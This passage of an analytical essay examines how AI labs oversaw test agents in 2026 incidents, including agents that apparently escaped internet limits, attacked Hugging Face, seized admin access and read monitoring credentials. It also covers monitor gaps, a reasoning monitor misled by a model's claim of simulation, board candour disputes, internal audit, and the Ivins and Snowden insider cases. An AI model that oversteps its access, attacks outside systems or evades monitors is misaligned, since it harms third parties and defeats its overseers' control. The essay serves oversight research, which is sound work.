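The Hugging Face case has the shortest lag of the first four, but that is little evidence of good monitoring at OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and could confirm the match as soon as OpenAI asked. Anthropic found its own incidents, but it took several times as long, and another lab's disclosure prompted the search. A short lag isn't always evidence of good oversight, since an outsider who notices a problem can shorten the delay considerably.

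Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) gives the figure of 15 minutes, a large contrast with the summer. By the time of the September alert, OpenAI had extended its automated monitoring to training and testing. The figure does not cover how long the company took to act on the alert.

### Nights and weekends

The attack on Hugging Face fell almost entirely within a weekend in California. The first recorded disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data came at 9.38 pm on Friday 10 July, San Francisco time, and the last dated step against the company came just before 6 pm on Sunday. OpenAI's chronology uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is seven hours ahead, so the attack begins on Saturday in that account.

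OpenAI says nobody was watching because its systems for monitoring models' reasoning, which covered many training runs and most internal coding, were not running on these tests. It does not cite the weekend as a reason. The agents had already been on the internet from Wednesday to Friday before the attack, and nobody had intervened. OpenAI also did not connect them with the attack during the following working week.

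OpenAI had people responding to incidents at weekends. On Sunday 5 July, during the Independence Day holiday weekend, responders opened a security incident at 12.50 pm local time and had a rebuilt service running by 6.16 pm. On Sunday 19 July, the alert came at 5.03 am and responders began stopping the tests at 10.37 am. During those five and a half hours, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI has not said when a person first read the alert or what took up the time before the tests stopped. Its report does not give staffing levels or shift patterns.

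The incident of 20 September also fell on a Sunday, but there is more evidence about what went wrong. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. Adding more people to the Sunday rota would not obviously have helped, because someone on duty had already seen the warning.

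Anthropic hasn't published the dates or times of its incidents, but it has said that each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Even the shortest would have outlasted a normal working day, so informal oversight could not have covered these tests. Labs need either automated monitoring or staff working in shifts to cover tests this long.

### Who could stop a run

On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff "advised" that stopping the test was unnecessary. It is unclear from this wording who made the decision, whether the researchers running the test could have refused to stop, and whether anyone more senior heard about it. OpenAI later promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that staff were unsure of these things in the summer. Executives had already told two worried employees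 that tests had to proceed quickly. That could have made an on-call engineer more reluctant to halt one, but none of the published accounts makes that connection.

The authority to restart tests matters as much as the authority to stop them. OpenAI let its cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July, two days after discovering the administrator-level break-in. Separation of duties would probably have helped most here, because a reviewer who had to approve the restart would have had reason to ask what the agents had been doing on the service, and the responders from 27 June could have answered.

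To stop its tests, a lab also has to know which ones are running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of models mainly responsible for the attack, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use and shut it down. It has since begun building company-wide tools that can find and halt tests by type of agent or task, so a responder would not need to know which team had started each run.

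IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that security advisers think OpenAI left broader questions about controls and governance unanswered. One of the larger gaps is in decision-making. The technical report times agents' actions to the minute in an event table but gives much less detail about what managers were told or decided.

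### Anthropic, Irregular and an unchecked assumption

Anthropic told its models in the test instructions that they had no internet access. Irregular's test environments did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Anthropic says neither company knew about the error until the July review. The fourth incident also happened in a test Irregular built, so the problem had existed in at least some of its tests since January.

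The division of work made such an error easy to miss. Irregular built the environment, while Anthropic supplied the models and told the models what they could reach. Either company could have discovered the mistake by trying to open an outside website from a test machine. But each may reasonably have thought that the other had checked, and Anthropic doesn't explain what the two had agreed. A second party improves safety only if it makes its own check instead of relying on the first party's assurance.

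Anthropic says that both companies could have checked every connection beforehand, watched the tests live and read the records more thoroughly. It also says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That seems the right approach for a lab, because the lab chooses the tester, decides to supply a model without the usual safeguards, and can refuse to continue if the tester's environment is unsafe. The tester is still responsible for the environment it builds. Irregular has been conducting its own investigation, and so far the account of the misunderstanding comes mainly from Anthropic.

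OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access but hadn't told the agents how they could use it, and the institute considers this a possible contributing cause. A contract that specifies only whether a test has internet access wouldn't address this problem. The lab and the tester also need to agree on what the model may do with the connection and who will end the test if it exceeds those limits.

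### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under the main new rule OpenAI announced on 18 August, its monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or test. The most severe alerts go to people on call at any hour.

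The new rule requires responders to pause a test unless they have a reason to let it continue. In June, the default was to let it run. On 19 July, the tests ran for more than five hours after the alert, so pausing them within 30 minutes would have prevented much of the later damage to OpenAI's own systems.

It is less clear that the rule would have changed anything on 27 June, because the responders did work out where the activity came from. If they can clear an alert because they can explain it, they might make the same decision again. The rule would have worked only if "false positive" meant that nothing unauthorised had happened, rather than that the cause had been found. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must always escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents, which should close that gap if staff follow it.

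False alarms will make the rule harder to follow, because pausing a large training run is expensive and people who have seen many harmless alerts learn to dismiss them. Anthropic found this in its own checks on training tasks, where human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from automated monitors and left faulty tasks in use.

The September incident was the first known failure of containment after the rule took effect. OpenAI took two and a half hours, five times the 30 minutes allowed. It then went further than the rule required by pausing all other training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. This was its second pause in under three months. It also added two independent layers of blocking controls and said it would not resume training that model.

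OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have come by Friday morning in San Francisco, with the whole working day ahead. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI tuned its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Somebody would also have had to act on the alert, and nobody acted on one in June.

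### What Anthropic changed, and when

Two of Anthropic's largest measures came before the July disclosures. For about a month starting in April, it froze all changes to the environments it uses for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks and tasks that a model could complete by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs.

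Also in early April, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their usual work, and most had met them by early summer. Among other changes, they reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights. But Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked model tests, especially those run by outside companies. While the engineers were working on internal systems, an outside tester's environment had an open internet connection that neither company had noticed.

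After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It also set new conditions for any organisation that tests an unreleased model with reduced safeguards against hacking. Tests should have no internet access by default, and someone must verify this before each one. The tester should confirm that the task is solvable, because a model stuck on an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere. The instructions must say what the model may and may not do. Monitoring must run throughout and, if a model exceeds its limits, alert a person and end the test.

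These conditions address what went wrong with Irregular, and the most valuable is probably checking the connection before every test. Anthropic doesn't say whether its own staff will repeat the tester's check. They should, at least for the most capable models, since the earlier arrangement failed when neither company noticed what the other had missed.

If a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, Anthropic's new monitor blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts someone. OpenAI's 30-minute rule still requires a person to decide, although the company eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. Anthropic's approach is better for work that continues through nights and weekends, because a mistaken shutdown wastes only some computing time and staff can restart the test in the morning.

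Automatic monitors have weaknesses too. When Anthropic tested its new tools on the old incidents, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate set of monitors, which reviews models' reasoning afterwards, missed one of the worst cases because it relied on the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

### Checking the labs' accounts

Members of Congress and former lab employees have objected that outsiders cannot verify these claims. The objection is especially hard to answer for claims about what employees did, because almost everything known about who saw which warning comes from the companies.

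OpenAI invited outside investigators, whose work is a serious independent check on what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises, during which the company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

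The outside investigation was not a check on OpenAI's oversight. It covered 26 June to 13 July, a period that began a month after staff first saw the message board and ended before OpenAI discovered its own role. It also excluded the company's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but only OpenAI's covers the missed warnings.

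A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. One comment is weak evidence of wider opinion, but the comparison is useful. An accident investigator would want to interview the on-call staff from 27 June and read their messages, and nobody outside OpenAI is known to have done either.

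Anthropic has agreed to broader terms with METR. The investigation is to last eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with the investigators. These terms could produce a much better account of what staff knew, if METR asks about it and can publish the answers.

Anthropic's revisions show why early company accounts need checking even when a company is candid. On 30 July, it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in how the models behaved. After further analysis, it said it should not have relied on what the models had written to make such strong claims about what they believed. Anthropic also found the fourth incident while preparing the records for METR, before METR's investigation had produced any findings.

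Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without a lab's help. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research organisation, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered his questions about it when his story appeared. But investigators can at best learn from such evidence what an agent did to someone else's system. To learn who at the lab saw the alert and what they decided, investigators need access to the lab's staff and records. Some reformers therefore want outside evaluators embedded in the labs and a legal duty to report incidents.

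## What OpenAI's board was told, and the case for internal audit

In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board while the leaders in charge of incident response did not. There had been a similar gap between the company's executives and its board of directors several years earlier. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Staff protested, Microsoft intervened, and he returned five days later. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board.

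### The launch of ChatGPT

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the directors who left, said on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. Altman replied at a conference that month that he strongly disagreed with her recollection. He said OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to be a low-key research preview, and that executives had often discussed release plans with the board. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues.

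At that stage the evidence was one person's recollection against another's. Toner has since repeated the claim under oath, in a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, an OpenAI cofounder, accused the company of improperly abandoning its nonprofit mission. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quotes Toner as saying, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time of the launch, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence would carry less weight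 on its own.

Witnesses can misremember even under oath, especially after more than three years. But this is a simple fact to remember, and Altman's 2024 reply doesn't really contradict the testimony. Executives could have discussed release plans in general without telling the outside directors that a chatbot was about to go live. Altman and two other executives were also directors and presumably knew, so "the board" should be read here as the outside directors.

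The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict concerned Musk's claims about the company's change of structure, so it does not settle whether Altman misled the directors.

### What Altman said about safety reviews

More seriously, Toner said on the same podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. One of these was a joint committee with Microsoft that reviewed new models before release.

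*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a board discussion in the winter of 2022 in which Altman told directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. An outside director learned of the test when an employee mentioned it in a hallway after a long board meeting where nobody had brought it up. Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, which are weaker evidence than testimony, but the claim about the three approvals would be easy to check against the committee's records.

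Mira Murati testified that, while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the legal team had cleared a later model to bypass the safety committee. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said no when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. According to Hagey's book, Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who had given no such advice. Her testimony concerns what Altman told an executive, so it supports Toner's complaint about the board only indirectly. It also doesn't establish that the model was released without review.

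Some executives had doubts about Altman long before the outside directors acted on theirs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He spent months collecting evidence and wrote the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner said the move to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided in her. Although Sutskever was a director himself, his concerns did not reach the other directors quickly.

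Not all the executives who shared these concerns wanted Altman to go. Murati wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever later supported Altman's return, saying he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. He regretted the dismissal but did not withdraw the memo, and he confirmed in court that he had written it.

Altman rejected the accusations in general terms. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026).

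### What the law firm found

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024.

OpenAI reported that the previous board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The company said the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that they had not conducted a full inquiry or given him a chance to answer their concerns.

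OpenAI has cited the finding about safety in answer to Toner, but the finding is compatible with her account. A director can distrust what the chief executive tells her about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement in November 2023, which said Altman had not been candid, accurately gave the directors' reasons. That is evidence that the directors were sincere, though not necessarily that they were right about him.

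The summary does not state whether Altman gave the directors false information or, if he did, what it was. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust. According to Tech Brew, which summarised reporting by the New Yorker, the investigation never produced a written report. If so, the three directors who joined as the review ended had to rely on what others told them about the evidence, even though the dispute was about whether directors were getting accurate information.

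### Three lines of defence

Many companies, particularly banks, divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called lines. The first line is the teams that make and sell products, who are responsible for the risks those products create. The second line is specialists in areas such as safety, security and compliance, who help those teams and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while a head of audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

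Suppose a lab wants to release a faster version of an existing model, and its rules require a safety review first, which the product team must request. A senior manager says the lawyers have exempted this version, and the team, which has a launch date to meet, takes his word for it.

The safety reviewers should now object, but they can't test a model that nobody has sent them. They will notice the omission only if they compare their list of reviews with the list of planned releases. It would be better if the release software blocked any version without the reviewers' recorded approval, and only the reviewers could grant exemptions. The team would then discover the missing review before the public got the model.

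If the release goes ahead anyway, an auditor can still find the gap. Some weeks later, she lists every version that reached users, using the deployment logs, and looks for a dated review of each. When she finds a version without one, the product team tells her about the exemption, so she asks the lawyers, who have no record of it. She reports this to the directors on the board's audit committee, without needing the chief executive's permission. She doesn't have to understand how the model works to do any of this.

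An auditor could probably have settled the question of the three GPT-4 enhancements in an afternoon by reading the safety committee's records. An auditor would have been less useful before ChatGPT's launch, because failing to notify directors is a breach only if a rule requires it. A short list of events that the board must hear about in advance would have been a simpler remedy. An auditor also usually finds a skipped review after the release, so most of the benefit of auditing comes from making people less willing to skip the next one.

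### Schuett's case, and the objections

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues that AI developers should adopt internal audit because most large listed companies already have it. Auditors could test whether a lab's evaluations of its models are reliable and whether the lab follows its own safety policy. He doubts that the people involved can judge these things impartially, since a finding that safeguards are inadequate might force an expensive pause. Like Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo, auditors could also give the board information that has not passed through executives. They could act as a confidential contact for employees who fear retaliation.

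He calls the OpenAI dispute a cautionary example but admits that it is hard to tell what an audit unit would have changed. His evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries, where researchers have associated it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These associations are suggestive, but they may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

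An obvious objection is that internal audit would cost money and cause delays. Schuett accepts that auditors would annoy researchers and might have held up GPT-4 for weeks or months beyond the six months OpenAI spent on safety work. He replies that rushing is expensive too, citing the roughly $100 billion in market value that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. This vivid example only weakly supports his argument, because investors punish visible errors, and a lab can skip a safety review many times without any visible harm.

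Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give a more practical answer by separating what an auditor might examine. Auditing a model's behaviour is expensive, and the results go out of date quickly. Auditing access controls, logs and monitoring costs less. Auditing how decisions are made and escalated is cheapest and disrupts releases little. The cheaper audits are also more relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI, where one failure was that warnings did not reach the right people. However, Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a lab that audited its release process once a year could release three more models before learning that the process had failed.

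Few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing, and using AI tools to help both. Gomez and colleagues suggest an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Either way, auditors may need to see logs, code and incident records across the whole company, which is the kind of broad insider access that access controls are supposed to limit. The 2025 paper proposes tiered access, controlled rooms for sensitive material and time limits on access. These restrictions would also make it easier for managers to keep inconvenient records from an auditor, so the board should hear about every request that managers refuse.

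Schuett acknowledges that executives often find informal ways to influence an audit unit, even when it is formally independent of management. He suggests combining it with outside auditors and independent testers. This seems right, though outsiders whom the executives hire and pay can come under their influence too. It would help if only the board could appoint or dismiss the head of audit and set her pay.

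His weakest reply is on false assurance, the risk that directors ask fewer questions because an auditor has approved something. He offers better public relations as a reason for labs to adopt internal audit, but mentions only in a footnote that companies may care more about being seen to have an audit than about its substance. The two points conflict, because a lab that wants an audit unit for its reputation has little reason to give it difficult work. Auditors could reduce the risk of false assurance by listing in each report what they did not examine.

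On balance, Schuett's case for internal audit is persuasive for checking whether required reviews took place, because the evidence is simple and the cost is low. It is less persuasive for judging whether a model is dangerous, because the methods are immature and auditors may know less than the people they audit.

### Models that are still inside the lab

A review before public release cannot prevent harm that a model causes earlier. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during testing. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had warned the year before in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. They expect companies to use their most capable models internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them, because a model that speeds up AI research gives its owner an advantage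 over competitors.

They propose that labs extend their safety policies to internal use. Before employees could use a highly advanced model, the lab would test it for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Written rules would set out who may use the model and for what, with levels of access based on need. Labs would also give selected staff and government agencies a description of the model's capabilities and safeguards before internal use began, and would agree on emergency plans with governments.

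Two new bodies would enforce this. An Internal Deployment Team would monitor use through software and human review, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about which models to use internally. The overseeing board is separate from the company's board of directors. Within the three lines, both bodies would mostly act as specialists who challenge other teams, so a lab would still need auditors to check them.

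Such a team might have helped OpenAI in May and June 2026, because both groups of staff who saw the agents' message board would have had one obvious place to report it. But a lab could easily write rules that cover the models staff use for everyday work and miss the models it is still testing. The rules would need to apply from the moment anyone can run a model.

### What the labs have

The published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic provide for several bodies or officers that do part of this work. The table describes them as the companies did in 2024 and 2025.

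| Body or officer | Who appoints | Who can overrule | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board | The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Recommendations on safety and security, September 2024 |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Senior executives | Senior executives, whose decisions the board can reverse | Conclusions in OpenAI's reports on new models |
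| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Decides jointly with the chief executive, under the board | Reports on the risks and safeguards of some models |

OpenAI's committee is the strongest of these on paper, because it consists of directors and can halt a release. But it depends on the company's staff for information, as the directors did in 2022. An audit unit reporting to the committee would give it a source of information that does not answer to the executives.

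Anthropic's officer has less distance from management. Jared Kaplan, who took over the role in October 2024, is a cofounder and the company's chief science officer, so he helps direct the research whose risks he assesses. He shares the decision with the chief executive. Outside influence comes mainly through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Employees can report breaches of the safety policy to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer himself go to the board. Anthropic has also published some of its breaches, such as a round of tests it completed three days late. The delay was minor, but publishing it gives outsiders some evidence that the company checks its compliance.

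According to Schuett, a Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind reviews work mainly against the company's ethical principles. Alphabet has internal auditors, but it isn't public whether they examine DeepMind's safety reviews. Schuett found no audit unit devoted to such work at any leading AI developer in 2024. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks extended to company-wide governance or compliance with safety policies. A voluntary European code for developers of general-purpose AI now asks signatories to assign responsibility for such assurance and to report the results to the board, but lets them decide who does the work.

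After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI's board set up a whistleblower hotline that employees and contractors can use anonymously. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and, according to press reports, created an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and executives, including Altman. An internal auditor would normally report to such a committee, because its directors still need somebody to collect the evidence. In a May 2026 letter, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and documents about the audit committee, noting that OpenAI had disclosed no details. The letter cites a report that Altman had proposed a roughly $500 million OpenAI investment in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million. Some employees reportedly stayed out of a Slack channel about the deal because they feared their comments might end up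 in court. An audit committee that relied on written records would not have learned what those employees thought, so auditors would have needed to interview them.

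## Lone and night-time access in other fields: the anthrax laboratory and the NSA

Security advisers urge AI labs to screen staff, watch for odd working hours and require a second person for dangerous actions. Biodefence laboratories and intelligence agencies adopted versions of these rules years ago, usually after something had gone wrong. Two American cases have enough public documentation to test the rules, although neither accused person has been tried.

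### Bruce Ivins's hours in the laboratory

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that he had acted alone. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no jury heard the evidence.

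Ivins worked in a "hot suite", a sealed laboratory where staff changed clothes on the way in and showered on the way out. He swiped a card whenever he entered or left, and investigators later added up the time he spent there in the evenings and at weekends.

| Period in 2001 | Ivins's off-hours time in the hot suite |
|---|---|
| January to July | 8 hours 48 minutes in total, or about 1 hour 15 minutes a month |
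| August | 11 hours 15 minutes |
| September | 31 hours 28 minutes |
| October | 16 hours 13 minutes |
| November | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| December | 3 hours 4 minutes |

Investigators concentrated on the nights before the two mailings. Ivins was alone in the suite for more than two hours on each of three nights from Friday 14 September, and the first letters were postmarked Tuesday 18 September. He then came in on eight consecutive nights from 28 September, for just over 15 hours in total, and the second batch of letters was mailed between 6 and 9 October. His notebooks recorded no experiment that needed so much time. He did note the health of a colleague's mice on the first five of those eight nights, but on three of them he stayed for well over an hour, which prosecutors thought far too long for the job. He told them he liked to get away from a difficult home life.

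The pattern is striking, but less clear than prosecutors suggested. They wrote that his hours returned to normal after October, yet his total for November was about five times his monthly average for January to July. About 20 of September's 31 hours fell outside the nights that prosecutors listed. Door records can't show whether he was growing spores during those hours or doing something innocent.

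Ivins's former colleagues disputed the prosecutors' reading of his hours. According to ProPublica's *The FBI Responds to Our Anthrax Stories*, access records showed that he often worked late in other laboratories and offices on the site, and colleagues said he was running animal experiments at the time. The FBI replied that what mattered was his long hours alone in the hot suite, since he had not kept such hours there before and never did again. This is a fair answer to the point about his late work elsewhere on the site, but a weaker one to the point about the animal experiments, which might have required him to be in the suite.

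They also disagreed about whether he could have made the powder there. Henry Heine, a microbiologist who had worked with him, estimated in ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins* that growing the spores without a fermenter would have taken 30 to 50 weeks of continuous labour. Prosecutors and a scientific panel thought a few days could be enough. Government lawyers defending a civil case contradicted the prosecutors by saying the suite lacked the equipment to dry the spores, but later withdrew the statement, according to Frontline's *Justice Department Retracts Statements on Anthrax Lab*.

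The scientific evidence doesn't resolve the dispute. A National Research Council committee reviewed it at the FBI's request and took no view on anyone's guilt. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the committee concluded that the science alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from. The genetic tests were consistent with Ivins's flask but "did not definitively demonstrate such a relationship", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Science in anthrax letter case comes under attack*. The case against him therefore depends heavily on circumstantial evidence, including his hours.

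Claire Fraser-Liggett, a geneticist whose work helped link the powder to Ivins's flask, told ProPublica that she would have voted to acquit him. But she also said that, given everything that later emerged, he should not have had access to a potential bioweapon.

### Why nobody asked at the time

The institute allowed Ivins to work alone at night, and many of his colleagues also came in at odd hours. The card system recorded every visit, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at the institute compared a scientist's hours with his usual pattern. FBI investigators did so only later, when they checked the door records against the laboratory notebooks.

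A supervisor could have made a rough version of that comparison in September 2001 by asking Ivins which experiment needed him there at night. Ivins might have lied, but the supervisor could then have checked the answer against Ivins's notebook.

The institute's control of the anthrax itself was no better. Everyone investigators interviewed regarded Ivins as the flask's sole custodian, and he kept its log. Investigators found 14 unrecorded withdrawals and about 220 millilitres of material that the log did not account for. But stricter bookkeeping might not have caught a theft. *Secret Reports* (Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) describes a 2002 review by Sandia National Laboratories, whose experts warned that a malicious worker could take a tiny amount and grow more. Spores are like computer files in that a thief can take a copy and leave the original apparently untouched.

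The Sandia team also found that the personnel database omitted 213 of the institute's employees and still listed 80 people who had left. These errors support the criticism of the institute's security, but they slightly weaken the case against Ivins, since more people may have been able to reach the spores than investigators assumed.

### What people knew about his condition

A few people knew alarming things about Ivins. He had told a therapist that he once planned to poison a former laboratory technician, and a year before the attacks he wrote that he might do "terrible things". Most of his colleagues thought he was a harmless eccentric who juggled at parties and played the keyboard at church, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*.

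Ivins's managers could have learned more. A panel of outside experts reviewed his psychiatric records under a court order and concluded that information about his disqualifying behaviour was available in his medical record "had it been pursued", according to Good Morning America's *Report 2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable*. Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist on the panel, gave examples in NTI's *Risky Business*. Ivins had written question marks beside questions about his mental health on his clearance forms, and nobody followed up. His therapists sent letters that nobody read because of their "length and illegibility".

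The panel read Ivins's file with hindsight, already knowing the FBI's conclusion, and its chair was a longtime FBI consultant. One of its 14 recommendations, according to The Washington Times (2011), was to make consent to the release of medical records a condition of a security clearance. Under such a rule, staff who fear losing their access may avoid treatment or tell their therapists less. Given the unread letters, a simpler improvement would be to make a named person responsible for reading whatever the employer already receives.

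### The rules that followed

The institute adopted an Army "biosurety" programme in 2003, five years before the FBI publicly identified Ivins. Under the programme, the institute began tracking germ stocks more closely, and staff who enter the hot suites must now have regular medical, mental health and behavioural screening.

Within a year of the Justice Department's finding against Ivins, two expert panels judged that existing monitoring of such scientists was sufficient. Culp (2013) accused officials and scientists of wishful thinking and dismissed the changes they had made as cosmetic.

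US regulations issued in October 2012 go further for anthrax and other especially dangerous agents. Laboratories must assess whether people are suitable before giving them access, keep assessing them afterwards, and provide a way for staff to report concerns about themselves or a colleague. Only people whom the responsible official has specifically approved may enter outside normal hours. The regulations have no general ban on working alone.

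The rule seems a reasonable compromise, because some experiments need attention at night and someone now has to answer for allowing access. But an official could satisfy it with a standing approval, which would have let Ivins in as before. Requiring approval for a specific experiment and period would be much stronger. Such attacks are so rare that it is hard to tell whether any of these rules has prevented one.

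Tiredness is a firmer reason than fear of sabotage to restrict risky changes at night, because there is better evidence that night work leads to mistakes. *Shift work, safety and productivity* (Folkard and Tucker, 2003) combined studies of industrial shift workers and found that the risk of accidents and injuries was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. The studies didn't cover software engineers, but they get tired too.

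### Snowden and the NSA's two-person rule

Edward Snowden worked as a contractor at a Hawaii site of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. For part of that time he was a system administrator, with the broad permissions that job often requires. He copied many classified documents and gave some to journalists, who began publishing them in June 2013. He says he wanted to expose unlawful surveillance. US prosecutors charged him with espionage offences and theft that month, but he has lived in Russia ever since.

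The NSA's controls at the site had gaps. Reuters reported that the agency had not installed its latest leak-detection software there because the site's network connection was too slow. The NSA also told Congress that a civilian employee had typed his password at Snowden's computer and that Snowden had captured it without the employee's knowledge. Snowden has denied stealing passwords.

Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a congressional hearing on 18 June 2013 that the agency was working on a two-person rule for system administrators. It would cover sensitive tasks such as entering a server room or moving data onto a portable drive. In August he announced that the NSA would replace about 90% of its roughly 1,000 administrators with automated systems.

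The NSA carried out only part of this. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had introduced two-person controls for data centres and machine rooms but did not consistently secure the equipment inside. It also had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully installed the technology for monitoring them. Two years later, the NSA's own inspector general reported that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person controls in data centres and equipment rooms. This was almost five years after Alexander's announcement, even though the NSA had a large budget and a very strong motive to make the changes.

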